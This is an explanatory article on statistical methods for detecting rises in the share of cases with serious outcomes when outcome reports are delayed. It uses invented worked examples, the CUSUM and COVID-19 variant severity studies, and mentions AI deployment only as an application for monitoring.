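# Statistical alarms for sudden rises in serious harm when outcome reports arrive late

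## What the alarm watches, and why late outcomes slow it

A severity alarm is a statistical rule for deciding when the share of cases with a serious outcome has probably risen. A case is the first event that a surveillance system counts and that may lead to harm, such as an infection, an operation or a conversation with an AI system. A serious outcome is the harm being monitored, such as death, hospital admission or self-harm. The rule compares incoming data with a baseline, the level expected when nothing has changed, and signals when a chosen statistic reaches an alarm threshold. This is hard because serious outcomes are reported days to months after the case, so the newest data, which matter most for an early warning, are also the least complete.

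Most of the methods come from four fields. Industrial quality control contributed the control chart, which plots production-line measurements and prompts an inspection when they fall outside set limits. Epidemiologists applied the idea to weekly counts of infections, hospital statisticians to deaths after surgery, and vaccine safety monitors to illness in the weeks after a dose. A company that deploys an AI system has similar data. It can count conversations almost immediately, but a user's self-harm happens elsewhere and later, and the company may learn of it from a complaint or a news story, or never. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that AI incident records typically carry the date of the report, which can be days to months after the event, and that raw counts depend on the amount of use and the likelihood that anyone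 reports, as well as the risk per use.

### More cases, or worse ones

In an invented example that the later sections also use, a service handles 500 cases a week, and on average 2% of them, or 10, end in a serious outcome. The risk then doubles overnight to 4%, or an average of 20 cases a week.

The weekly number of serious outcomes would also have doubled, from 10 to 20, if the service had taken on 1,000 cases a week at the old risk of 2%. Someone who sees only the number of outcomes cannot tell whether cases or risk increased. Growth in cases may call for more staff or hospital beds, while a rise in risk calls for a search for whatever has gone wrong.

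The severity rate is the probability that a case starting at a given time ends in a serious outcome. *Estimating Time-Varying Epidemic Severity Rates with Adaptive Deconvolution* (Goldwasser, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines it separately for each time t, because treatments, vaccines and new variants can change it. A familiar example is the case fatality risk, which *Estimation of outbreak severity* (Epiverse-TRACE, 2024), a tutorial for outbreak analysts, describes as the probability of death given a confirmed diagnosis. Any estimate needs a count of outcomes and a count of the cases that could have produced them. Health authorities tend to find the sickest patients first, so the case count can miss milder infections, and the risk is then higher among known cases than among everyone infected.

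The number of cases and their severity can move in opposite directions. In *Trends in Disease Severity and Health Care Utilization*, Iuliano, Brunkard and colleagues (2022) compared the highest weekly averages of daily cases and deaths before and after the Omicron variant of the coronavirus displaced Delta in the United States. Cases reached 798,976 a day, 386% above the Delta peak, while deaths reached 1,854 a day, 4% below it. Deaths per 1,000 cases, with deaths lagged by three weeks, fell from 13 to 9. Average deaths in the Omicron period were highest on 15 January 2022, the last day of the data, so they may well have kept rising. Home tests probably kept many Omicron infections out of the case count, which would make the true ratio even lower.

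An earlier variant, Alpha, did raise severity, while UK case numbers were climbing steeply and hospitals were under strain. *Risk of mortality in patients infected with SARS-CoV-2 variant of concern 202012/1* (Challen, Brooks-Pollock and colleagues, 2021) compared 54,906 pairs of people who had tested positive, one probably infected with Alpha and the other with an older variant. The study matched each pair on sex, ethnicity, deprivation and area, and closely on age and test date, so that crowded hospitals would affect both groups alike. Within 28 days of the test, an average of 227 people in the Alpha group had died, compared with 141 in the other group, or 4.1 deaths per 1,000 cases compared with 2.5.

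Researchers found this without an alarm. A quirk of one laboratory test showed which variant each person probably had, so they could compare two groups over the same weeks. When nobody has yet identified a change, a surveillance system has no such labels for its cases. It can only compare recent cases with earlier ones, and the outcome data for recent cases are incomplete.

### Three dates for one harm

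Each serious outcome has three dates: when the case began, when the harm occurred and when the report arrived. *Comparison of two COVID-19 mortality measures used during the pandemic response* (Seghezzo, 2024) found that COVID-19 deaths in England occurred a median of 10 days after a positive test and were reported an average of about 3 days after that. Official statistics often use "reporting delay" only for the time between the harm and the report. Here it means the whole time from the start of the case to the arrival of the report, because both intervals delay the alarm.

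Faster reporting can shorten only the second interval. In the Alpha comparison, Challen and colleagues found no significant difference in death rates between the two groups over the first 14 days, but from day 15 to day 28 the Alpha group died at 2.4 times the rate of the other. Even if every death had been reported instantly, the reports would have shown little difference in the first two weeks after infection.

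The second interval depends heavily on the kind of harm. *Impact of registration delays on mortality statistics in England and Wales* (2023), from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), reports that the median time from a death to its registration was five days in 2021. But registrars recorded only 0.1% of suicides within a week, and the most common wait, covering 38.6% of them, was three to six months. For drug-related deaths, the most common wait was six months to a year. A coroner has to investigate such deaths before anyone can register them, so a system that relied on registrations to watch for self-harm would run months behind.

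Analysts also have to choose which date to group deaths by. ONS bases most of its mortality publications on the date of registration, which keeps the figures timely and stable, but a week's total then includes deaths from many earlier weeks. The Swedish Public Health Agency used the date of death for COVID-19, so its recent figures kept growing as reports arrived. *Nowcasting Covid-19 statistics reported with delay* (Altmejd, Rocklöv and Wallin, 2020) recounts that daily deaths at the peak first seemed to level out at around 60, but were close to 120 once the reports were in more than two weeks later. Because the latest days were always the least complete, the curve appeared to fall whether or not deaths were falling. Our World in Data considers neither choice necessarily better but warns that mixing them distorts comparisons between countries and over time.

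There is a good reason to group severity data by the date of the case, or by the nearest recorded date. A change in risk affects cases from the moment it happens, so only data grouped this way can show a clean break between old and new risk. The drawback is a longer wait. *Nowcasting the 2022 mpox outbreak in England* (Overton, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) explains that the date of infection was rarely available, and that dates closer to it, such as the date of the first symptom, could take longer to reach public health teams. The same wait affects the tracking of coronavirus variants in the United States. *Collaborative estimation and evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 variant nowcasting in the United States* (2026) describes a forecasting project that counts genetic sequences by the day of the swab and collects new estimates each week, reaching back 31 days.

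### The reporting triangle

A cohort is all the cases that began in the same period, here one week. In the invented example, 20% of a cohort's serious outcomes are reported in the week the cases began, then 30%, 25%, 15% and 10% over the next four weeks. The delay distribution is the running total of these shares, so 20% of the eventual reports have arrived by the end of the first week, then 50%, 75%, 90% and 100% by the end of each following week.

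Suppose the risk doubles at the start of week 6. The expected reports at the end of week 8, shown below, are averages, which is why they include fractions.

| Cases began in | Same week | 1 week later | 2 weeks later | 3 weeks later | 4 weeks later | Reported so far | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Week 5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | | 9 | 10 |
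| Week 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 | | | 15 | 20 |
| Week 7 | 4 | 6 | | | | 10 | 20 |
| Week 8 | 4 | | | | | 4 | 20 |

Statisticians call this layout a reporting triangle because the filled cells form a triangle, with the lower right corner still empty. Some authors name the missing cells instead; *Modelling reporting delays for disease surveillance data* (2017) calls them the "run-off triangle". The risk has doubled and stayed there, but the column of reports so far shows 10, 9, 15, 10 and 4, which looks like a brief rise followed by a recovery.

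A nowcast estimates how many events have already happened, including those not yet reported. Overton and colleagues describe the task as completing the triangle into a square. With cohorts of cases, the task also includes predicting future harm, because some of the empty cells stand for harm that has yet to occur. Epiverse-TRACE notes that the list of cases at any moment includes both people who will die but have not yet and people whose deaths are still unreported. *Nowcasting fatal COVID-19 infections on a regional level in Germany* (2020) gives an example of one partly filled row, the infections registered on 5 May 2020. Nine days later, 25 of those patients were known to have died, and the model estimated that the eventual total would be about 50.

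The triangle's first column still shows the sudden change, running 2, 2, 4, 4, 4, with the step in the right place. But these counts are too small to support an alarm on their own, because an ordinary week with a mean of 2 same-week reports will produce 4 or more about one time in seven by chance.

### The step becomes a climb

Many systems count the reports that arrive in each calendar week, regardless of cohort. In the triangle, this means adding along a diagonal. For week 8, the sum is 4 from that week's cases, 6 from week 7, 5 from week 6, 1.5 from week 5 and 1 from week 4, or 17.5 in all.

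| Week | Reports from cases before the rise | Reports from cases after the rise | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| 7 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 15 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The risk doubled in an instant, but the expected count needs five weeks to double. The general rule comes from Goldwasser and colleagues, whose model gives the expected number of outcomes at time t as a sum over all earlier periods:

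expected reports(t) = sum over k of cases(t − k) × π(k) × p(t − k)

Here p is the severity rate of a cohort and π(k) is the share of its outcomes that arrive k weeks later. In week 7 the expected count is 500 × 0.2 × 0.04, plus 500 × 0.3 × 0.04, plus 500 × 0.5 × 0.02 for all older cohorts, which is 4 + 6 + 5 = 15. When the number of cases is constant, the count is proportional to a weighted average of the severity rates of the past five weeks, which blurs any sharp change. Dividing by the week's cases does not correct this. In week 6, dividing 12 reports by 500 cases gives a severity rate of 2.4%, when the true rate is already 4%. Removing this bias requires a delay-corrected estimate of severity.

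### False alarms and detection delay

The figures so far are all averages, and real counts vary around them. If serious outcomes are rare and independent, the weekly count of reports roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for such events. With a mean of 10, the standard deviation is about 3.2, so a week with 13 reports is unremarkable.

If the threshold is 12 reports, the number expected in the first week of the doubled risk, an ordinary week reaches it about 30% of the time. The system would then give a false alarm, a signal when the severity rate has not risen, roughly every third week, or about 16 times a year. It would still catch the real rise in week 6 only 54% of the time, because a count with a mean of 12 often falls below 12. In *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks*, Allévius and Höhle (2018) regard alarms as useless if they come too often to investigate properly,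 but concede that missing an important outbreak is fatal too.

A threshold of 20 removes nearly all the false alarms. The mean time to the first false alarm, called the average run length (ARL), grows from 3.3 weeks to about 290. But the detection delay, the time from the true rise to the alarm, also grows. The chance of an alarm in week 6 is now 2%, and the chance of one by the end of week 8 is 41%. If every outcome had become known in the week of its case, those chances would have been 53% and 90% at the same threshold.

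Detection delay, the time from the rise in harm to the alarm, is therefore different from reporting delay, the time from a case to the report of its outcome. In the example, reporting delay averages 1.65 weeks, whatever rule the system uses. Detection delay depends on the threshold, the size of the rise and how late the reports are. Some detection delay would remain even with instant reports, because a single week's count can fall below the threshold by chance. Rules that accumulate evidence over several weeks, such as the CUSUM, usually reduce that part of the delay.

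In the example, each week of detection delay leads to 10 extra serious outcomes. The three cohorts since the rise are expected to have 60 serious outcomes in total, but only 29, about half, have been reported by the end of week 8.

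## Estimating severity while outcomes are still arriving

An estimate of the severity rate has to allow for serious outcomes that are still unreported. This is fairly easy if the service can link each report to its case. In the invented example, 75% of the eventual reports from the week 6 cohort should have arrived by the end of week 8, so the service divides the cohort's 15 reports by 75% of its 500 cases, or 375. This gives 4%, the true rate. The same calculation also gives 4% for week 7 (10 ÷ 250) and week 8 (4 ÷ 100). But the week 8 figure is based on four reports, so chance can easily move it by two percentage points in either direction.

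It is often impossible to link each case to its outcome. Goldwasser and colleagues note that health authorities generally could not follow individual COVID-19 patients in real time on a large scale. Analysts had to estimate severity from daily or weekly totals of new cases and newly reported deaths.

### Deaths to date over cases to date

The simplest estimator divides everything reported so far by every case so far:

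estimate(t) = outcomes reported up to t ÷ cases up to t

While case numbers are growing, dividing deaths so far by cases so far underestimates the fatality risk, because the denominator includes many recent cases whose outcomes are not yet known. In *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* (2015), Lipsitch, Donnelly and colleagues give the rule of thumb that the estimate is too low by roughly the factor by which the epidemic grows during the reporting delay. If deaths are reported three weeks after cases and cases double every two weeks, that factor is 2^(3/2), or about 2.8. A disease that kills 10% of known cases would then appear to kill about 3.5%.

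Another fault of this estimator, when used for an alarm, is that it never drops old cases. If the risk in the invented example had doubled after 50 weeks of steady data instead of five, the estimate would be 2.06% five weeks after the doubling.

### The lagged ratio

The usual remedy is to divide the latest reports by the cases of a single earlier period:

estimate(t) = reports(t) ÷ cases(t − L)

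L is a typical reporting delay. Goldwasser's doctoral thesis, *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026), examines these ratios in detail and describes the lagged ratio as the standard choice in research and public health practice.

The crudest version sets L to zero and divides this week's reports by this week's cases. Suppose the severity rate is 2% throughout, and cases have grown by half each week to reach 500. The four earlier cohorts were smaller, at about 333, 222, 148 and 99 cases, so few of this week's reports come from them. The expected total this week is 5.75 reports, and the estimated severity is 1.15%. If cases have instead fallen by a third each week to reach 500, the earlier cohorts had 750, 1,125, 1,688 and 2,531 cases. The expected total is then 22.25 reports, and the estimate is 4.45%. A waning wave with no change in risk therefore looks slightly worse than the real doubling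 to 4%.

A lag of two weeks, close to the average reporting delay of 1.65 weeks, brings these figures to 2.59% and 1.98%. The second is nearly right, but only while cases keep falling. If cases level off at 500, then two weeks later the lagged ratio compares those 500 cases with reports that still include late ones from earlier, larger cohorts. The expected count is 12 reports, which raises the estimate to 2.4%. The same estimate is expected in the first week after severity truly doubles with steady cases, so the lagged ratio cannot distinguish that doubling from a levelling-off in cases.

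### The convolutional ratio

A better denominator uses the whole delay distribution instead of one typical delay. Nishiura, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2009), in *Early Epidemiological Assessment of the Virulence of Emerging Infectious Diseases*, developed the idea and tried it on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Hong Kong, where the final fatality risk was known, before turning to the 2009 swine flu pandemic. They divided deaths to date by the number of cases whose outcomes should have become known by then:

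estimate(t) = reports up to t ÷ sum over j of cases(j) × F(t − j)

F is the delay distribution. The version for a changing severity rate keeps only the latest week's reports, and matches them with the cases expected to have resolved in that week:

estimate(t) = reports(t) ÷ sum over k of cases(t − k) × π(k)

Here π(k) is again the share of outcome reports that arrives k weeks after the case. Mathematicians call such a weighted sum over past values a convolution, hence the name convolutional ratio. The denominator is about 288 cases in the growing wave and 1,112.5 in the waning wave, and both estimates are exactly 2%.

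Epiverse-TRACE offers this estimator in its free software package, cfr. The software treats the denominator as a number of trials and the deaths as successes, and calculates a confidence interval from the binomial distribution. According to the documentation, the interval is probably too narrow when users treat the delay distribution as exactly known.

They rarely do, especially early on. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* explains that observed delays are shorter than the true ones during exponential growth, because many cases are recent and their slower outcomes have not happened yet. In the growing wave above, the reports arriving in any one week have an average delay of 1.1 weeks, compared with a true average of 1.65 weeks. An analyst who used the observed delays without correction would count too many cases as resolved and estimate the severity at 1.66% instead of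 2%.

### Why the correct delay distribution is not enough

The convolutional ratio rests on the assumption that severity has been constant for as long as reports take to arrive. An alarm exists to detect the moment when that stops being true. Goldwasser derives the resulting bias, assuming that the analyst knows the delay distribution perfectly:

bias(t) = sum over k of w(k) × [p(t − k) − p(t)]

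The weight w(k) is the share of the denominator that comes from cases k weeks ago, and p is the severity rate. In week 6 of the invented example, 80% of the weight falls on cohorts whose severity was 2%, but the current rate is 4%. The bias is therefore 0.8 × (2 − 4), or −1.6 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 4% to the 2.4% found earlier. Estimates are always too low when severity has been rising steadily and too high when it has been falling steadily.

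How long the error lasts depends on the trend in cases. The table gives the expected convolutional ratio after severity doubles from 2% to 4%.

| Week after the doubling | Cases steady | Cases growing by half each week | Cases falling by a third each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.40% | 2.70% | 2.18% |
| Second | 3.00% | 3.39% | 2.58% |
| Third | 3.50% | 3.78% | 3.09% |
| Fourth | 3.80% | 3.93% | 3.54% |
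| Fifth | 4.00% | 4.00% | 4.00% |

A rise in severity is hardest to detect while a wave is waning, because most reports then come from the older, larger cohorts. During this period, the crude same-week ratio increases even if severity is unchanged.

### A missed rise and a false one

Goldwasser tested the lagged and convolutional ratios on American COVID-19 data from November 2020 to December 2022. The severity rate was the share of patients admitted to hospital who died. Admissions came from reports to the federal health department, and deaths came from Johns Hopkins University's daily counts, which grouped them by the date they were reported. He used a lag of 20 days for the lagged ratio and a delay distribution with the same mean for the convolutional ratio.

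There is no perfect record of the true rate, so Goldwasser built a benchmark from a survey of 601 hospitals. He scaled the survey's figures up to allow for deaths outside hospital and smoothed the result. The benchmark may be too high in late 2022, but he found the same broad pattern with other benchmarks.

When the Delta variant arrived in the summer of 2021, the benchmark rose well before either ratio did, so a warning based on the ratios would have come late. In the spring of 2022, as the first Omicron wave ended, both ratios rose even though severity was falling. The benchmark stayed near 15% until April and then dropped to 9% over about two months, during which the lagged ratio approached 30%. Daily admissions had dropped from over 20,000 in mid-January to 1,500 by 1 April, so deaths from the large January cohorts were being counted against a small number of new patients.

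To isolate the effect of the case trend, Goldwasser kept the real admissions but simulated deaths at a constant 10% severity, with no random noise. The lagged ratio still reached 13% when deaths took 12 days on average to arrive, and 15% when they took 24. The convolutional ratio, which used the true delay distribution, stayed at 10%. It is the better of the two ratios, though the Delta result shows that it can also be late.

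### Deconvolution: estimating the whole curve

Goldwasser and colleagues drop the assumption that severity is constant. Their method, deconvolution, infers a separate severity rate for each cohort from the reports. It starts from the expected number of reports at each time, μ(t), which is again the sum of cases × π × p over past cohorts.

The computer then searches for the severity rates that make the observed reports most probable. If the reports follow a Poisson distribution, this means minimising

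sum over t of [μ(t) − reports(t) × log μ(t)]

On its own, this has no single best answer. The first reports on record come partly from cohorts that began before the records did, so there are more unknown severity rates than report counts. Many different curves fit the data equally well, including some that swing wildly from one day to the next. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore add a penalty for changes in severity:

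λ × sum over t of |p(t + 1) − p(t)|

A larger λ gives a smoother curve. The penalty uses absolute changes because squared ones would blur a sudden rise. If changes were squared, a single step of 2 percentage points would add 4 to the penalty and four steps of half a point would add only 1 in total, so the fitted rise would tend to be gradual. With absolute changes, both add 2. The fitted curve then consists of flat stretches separated by a few jumps, which suits a risk that changes overnight. Other versions penalise changes in slope or curvature and produce joined straight lines or smooth curves. To choose λ, the researchers leave out every fifth day's count in turn and check how well the remaining data predict the omitted counts.

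Qu, Lee and Lam (2022), in *A novel method to monitor COVID-19 fatality rate in real-time*, had already used the flat-stretch penalty with a simpler measure of fit. Their estimates were unstable for the most recent days, which are the ones that matter for an alarm. The newest severity rate affects only one report count, and most of that count comes from older cases. For use in real time, Goldwasser and colleagues add a further penalty on recent changes:

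γ × sum over recent t of [p(t) − p(t − 1)]² ÷ F(T − t)

With the invented delay distribution, the penalty on a change between last week and this week is five times the square of the change, because only 20% of this week's reports have arrived. The penalty is twice the square for a change one week earlier, and equal to the square for a change four weeks earlier. The method also doesn't allow a new bend at the end of the curve. In the flat-stretch version, this forces the last two severity rates to be equal. That matters little with daily data, but with weekly data a doubling in the newest week could not appear as a separate jump until a week later. The larger penalty on recent changes and the constraint on bends both make the latest estimate steadier and slower to move.

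### How much deconvolution helps

To measure the error, Goldwasser and colleagues simulated deaths using a known severity rate and real hospital admissions for the United States and each of the 50 states. They assigned one fatality rate to each of the four main coronavirus variants and averaged these rates, weighted by how common each variant was at the time. Each method produced weekly estimates over about two years, 2021 and 2022, and they repeated the simulation ten times. Deconvolution and the convolutional ratio both used the true delay distribution.

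| Method | Average error in real time (percentage points) | Average error in hindsight (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lagged ratio | 2.70 | 1.66 |
| Convolutional ratio | 2.29 | 0.83 |
| Deconvolution, flat stretches | 1.85 | 0.67 |
| Deconvolution, straight lines | 1.93 | 0.69 |
| Deconvolution, smooth curves | 1.98 | 0.71 |

Averaged across regions, deconvolution reduced the real-time error by 11% to 17% compared with the convolutional ratio and by 24% to 29% compared with the lagged ratio. The gain is modest, and the lowest real-time error is still almost three times the lowest error in hindsight. Part of that gap exists because the real-time simulation used noisier death counts and longer delays to imitate the data available at the time.

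The researchers repeated the real-time test with delay distributions whose means were 1, 3 or 5 days too short or too long. All the methods became less accurate as the error grew, but deconvolution kept roughly the same advantage over the convolutional ratio. It also remained more accurate when the true delays varied with the dominant variant. But an error of five days is fairly small, and a sudden change in reporting speed could cause a larger one.

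For an alarm, these results leave two important gaps. First, the experiments measured average error over two years, and a method can have a low average error but still respond late to the few changes that matter. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that tuning nearly always chose the longest available smoothing window for the ratios, four weeks, which would seriously slow the detection of a change. Second, deconvolution does not yet have confidence intervals, which they leave to future work. If the estimate rises from 2% to 3%, a user has no standard way to tell whether chance could explain it.

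### Cases that never enter the count

All four estimators take the number of cases as given, so none corrects for health authorities' tendency to find the sickest patients first, which Lipsitch and colleagues call preferential ascertainment of severe cases. This tendency makes the disease look more severe than it is, while the delay in reporting deaths makes it look less severe during a growing outbreak. The two errors can partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

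In the invented example, suppose that the 500 known cases are half of the 1,000 that occur, and that the service knows of all 10 serious outcomes. The estimated severity is then 2%, although the risk across all cases is 1%. An alarm can still work if the known share of cases stays the same, because a doubling of the risk still doubles the estimate. But if detection changes, the estimate can rise when the risk has not. If half of the cases that used to be reported, all of them mild, are no longer reported, the same 10 outcomes over 250 known cases give an estimate of 4%, and correcting for delay will not remove that false rise.

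Lipsitch and colleagues note that laboratory testing may bring milder infections into the count, but may also worsen the bias toward severe cases if doctors mainly test the sickest patients. Correcting this bias requires outside information about how the known cases compare with all cases, such as data from a survey of the whole population.

### How researchers found Alpha's higher death rate

These problems combined in the emergency caused by the Alpha variant. British laboratories first detected it in September 2020, but it attracted attention because it was spreading, well before anyone had evidence that it was deadlier. GeneMedi's *Investigation of novel SARS-COV-2 variant*, a copy of the first official briefing, describes an investigation on 8 December into rising infections in Kent. Genetic sequences were available for only 4% of the county's cases, but these revealed a large cluster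 of closely related viruses. Officials reclassified the variant as a "variant of concern" on 18 December, according to Public Health England's *Investigation of novel SARS-CoV-2 variant*.

The first severity comparison, in late December, found no significant difference in deaths or hospital admissions. On 15 January 2021, the government's advisory group on respiratory viruses received two analyses that did find one. Horby, Huntley and colleagues (2021) presented the evidence to the government's main scientific advisers on 21 January in *Note on B.1.1.7 severity*, which called a higher risk of death "a realistic possibility". The Scientist reported that Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the finding at a news conference the next day. This was about six weeks after the Kent investigation.

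Researchers linked individual records of positive community tests to death records and identified Alpha by the laboratory quirk that distinguished it from older variants. The London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated that people with Alpha died at 1.35 times the rate of others, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.08 to 1.68. Imperial College London put the ratio of case fatality risks at 1.36 by one method and 1.29 by another, and the University of Exeter put the ratio of death rates at 1.91. These analyses adjusted for age, place and time in different ways, but they drew on the same linked data, so they did not independently confirm one another. That dataset covered only about 8% of the coronavirus deaths in the period.

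Restricting an analysis to people with complete follow-up avoids the bias from late deaths, but it can leave too few cases early in an epidemic, as Lipsitch and colleagues had warned. Public Health England ran into this problem after matching 92,207 people who probably had Alpha with the same number who did not. The agency first analysed only those with a full 28 days of follow-up. It found 25 deaths among 14,939 Alpha cases and 26 among 15,555 others, a risk ratio of 1.00. The confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 1.73, so the data were compatible with either a large increase or a large decrease in risk. On 19 January the agency linked newly arrived death records to the whole matched cohort. There were now 104 deaths in the Alpha group and 65 in the other, and the ratio was 1.65, with an interval of 1.21 to 2.25. Many of these people had still not completed 28 days, but because they were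 matched by week of test, follow-up was about equally incomplete in both groups.

By 11 February, Horby, Bell and colleagues (2021) had raised their assessment from a realistic possibility to "likely" in *Update note on B.1.1.7 severity*. The estimates were also converging. On a comparable definition, the London figure rose from 1.28 in January to 1.58 in February, and was 1.55 (interval 1.39 to 1.72) in March in *Increased mortality in community-tested cases of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7* by Davies, Jarvis and colleagues (2021). The Exeter figure fell from 1.91 to 1.7, and then to 1.64 in the published study by Challen and colleagues. The early warnings of increased severity were correct, but the size of the increase remained uncertain for weeks.

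Analyses of area totals were less convincing. Horby and colleagues also reported a comparison of local authorities with different shares of Alpha. It suggested 1.4 times as many hospital admissions per case and 1.4 times as many deaths per admission, but they advised caution because other things that affect admissions and deaths had changed over the same weeks.

Most studies of hospital patients did not find the increase in deaths. *SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 is associated with greater disease severity among hospitalised women* followed 2,147 inpatients and found an overall death rate for Alpha 1.01 times that for other variants (interval 0.79 to 1.28). This need not contradict the community studies. *Biological Properties of SARS-CoV-2 Variants*, a review, cites an English estimate that people with Alpha were 1.52 times as likely to enter hospital within 14 days of a positive test. If a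 variant makes infected people 50% more likely to enter hospital, and patients die there at the same rate as before, deaths per infection rise by 50% but deaths per admission do not change. An alarm that counted hospital admissions as its cases could therefore have missed most of the rise in Alpha's severity, however well it corrected for late reports.

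## Setting a threshold when outcomes are known at once

To turn an estimate of severity into an alarm, someone must set a threshold. The theory is easiest to follow without reporting delay, so suppose the service in the invented example learns of every serious outcome in the week the case began. The weekly count then has a mean of 10 until the risk doubles, and 20 from that week on.

### Thresholds for a single week

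The simplest rules use only the latest count and signal if it is improbably high. In the example, a threshold of 19 gives an average run length (ARL) of about 139 weeks.

In practice the mean is unknown, so the analyst has to predict it from past data. To set the threshold, the EARS method of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) averages the previous seven counts and, in its best-known form, adds three standard deviations. Allévius and Höhle show that this gives too many false alarms when counts are small. In their example, with an average of 7.1 cases, the chance of a false alarm is 0.68% per period instead of the intended 0.135%. With counts a quarter of that size, it is 9.5%.

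A baseline made of recent weeks also includes any rise in those weeks, which raises the threshold. Salmon, Schumacher and Höhle (2016), in *Monitoring Count Time Series in R*, ran a version of EARS on German salmonella reports from 2011. It detected an outbreak caused by sprouts, but the outbreak then raised the threshold so much that a smaller one straight afterwards would have gone unnoticed. A lasting rise in severity has the same effect, so if EARS misses the doubling for seven weeks, the doubled rate becomes the baseline.

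The Farrington method, which Salmon and colleagues describe as the method of choice at European public health institutes, looks further back. To judge one week, it takes the same week in each of several earlier years, plus a few weeks on either side. Four years and three weeks on either side give 28 reference counts. A regression fits their average level, and a trend if there is clear evidence of one. The method then gives less weight to unusually high counts, which probably come from past outbreaks, and fits the regression again. The threshold is

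μ + z × √(φμ + variance of the estimate of μ)

Here μ is the predicted count, z sets the chance of a false alarm, and φ measures overdispersion as the ratio of the counts' variance to that of a Poisson distribution with the same mean. With μ = 10, 28 reference weeks, no trend and z = 2.33 for a 1% chance, the threshold is 17.5 if φ is 1 and 19.2 if φ is 1.5. In the first case the system signals at 18 or more reports, which occurs 1.4% of the time if counts follow a Poisson distribution with mean 10. This exceeds 1% because the formula assumes a normal distribution, which is symmetrical, whereas small counts have a longer upper tail.

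An improved version uses a negative binomial distribution, which allows for both the long tail and the overdispersion. It uses all the past data with a seasonal term, and reduces the weight of high counts less severely than the original does. It also leaves the most recent 26 weeks out of the baseline, so a new rise cannot raise the threshold during its first half year. On the 2011 salmonella data, the improved method gave fewer alarms than the original and still detected the summer outbreak. The regression can also include the number of cases, so that growth in cases alone does not set off the alarm.

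Influenza thresholds have to allow for a peak every winter. For its traditional mortality threshold, the CDC fits a seasonal curve to five years of data on the weekly share of deaths due to pneumonia and influenza, then sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the curve. If the variation is normally distributed, about one ordinary week in 20 exceeds the threshold, so a single crossing is weak evidence of an unusual rise. The World Health Organization (WHO) has countries compare measures of severity, such as the share of hospitalised influenza patients who need intensive care, with their own past seasons and grade them on a scale up to "extraordinary". These comparisons can identify an unusually bad winter, but they can miss a real increase in severity that stays within the range of past winters.

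Single-week rules are based on the control chart that Walter Shewhart devised for factories, and they are good at catching a large, sudden jump. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) reports that a Shewhart chart based on likelihood ratios gives the best possible chance of an alarm at the moment of the change, for a given rate of false alarms. But these rules judge each week's count alone, so several moderately high weeks in a row never trigger an alarm, even though together they would be very unlikely under the baseline.

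### The CUSUM

E. S. Page proposed the CUSUM in 1954 to keep that evidence. It scores each week by the log likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the count is if severity has doubled than if it has not. For a Poisson count x with a mean of 10 before the rise and 20 after it, the ratio is 2^x × e^(−10), so

score = x ln 2 − 10

A count of 15 or more gives a positive score, and a count of 14 or fewer a negative one. The average score is 10 × 0.693 − 10 = −3.07 before the rise and 20 × 0.693 − 10 = +3.86 after it. A plain running total of the scores would therefore drift down for as long as nothing changed, then turn upwards. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, derive the CUSUM as a rule for detecting that turn. It measures how far the total has climbed above its lowest point so far, which is the same as restarting at zero whenever the sum would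 become negative:

CUSUM this week = max(0, CUSUM last week + score)

Without the restart, a year of quiet weeks would lower the score to about −160, and the score would then take about 40 weeks of doubled risk to return to zero.

The table shows the calculation for an invented series in which the risk doubles in week 6. The alarm threshold is ln 104, or 4.64, which guarantees an ARL of at least 104 weeks. The last column gives a related statistic used to explain the guarantee.

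| Week | Serious outcomes | Score | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3.76 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 12 | −1.68 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 16 | +1.09 | 1.09 | 3.54 |
| 4 | 7 | −5.15 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 11 | −2.38 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 18 | +2.48 | 2.48 | 13.0 |
| 7 | 18 | +2.48 | 4.95 | 167 |

The high count in week 3 raises the CUSUM briefly, and the low count in week 4 cancels the rise. The alarm comes in week 7, the second week of the doubled risk, although neither week's count reached the single-week threshold of 19. This timing is typical because, after the doubling, the expected evidence is 3.86 at the first weekly update and 7.73 at the second, which is above the alarm threshold of 4.64.

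### Why the threshold guarantees 104 weeks

The Shiryaev-Roberts statistic, R, uses the likelihood ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

R this week = (1 + R last week) × likelihood ratio

R is easiest to understand as the total amount held by a group of gamblers. Each week a new gambler joins and bets £1, at fair odds, that severity has already doubled. Each bet pays out the likelihood ratio for every pound staked, and every gambler bets all of their winnings again the following week.

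When severity has not changed, the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, so the bets neither gain nor lose money on average. R is therefore expected to grow only by the new £1 each week, so its average value at the first alarm equals the average number of weeks that have passed. If the system signals when R reaches 104, then R is at least 104 at every alarm, and the average number of weeks must also be at least 104. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023) prove in *E-detectors* that the ARL is at least A for any threshold A.

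The same guarantee covers the CUSUM. On the scale of money, the CUSUM tracks only the richest gambler, who can never have more than all the gamblers combined, so it cannot reach the threshold before R does. For the same reason, the guarantee can be very conservative for the CUSUM, as Shin and colleagues point out. With Poisson counts and a threshold of 4.64, the CUSUM's true ARL is about 700 weeks. A threshold of 2.9 would give an ARL of about 120 weeks.

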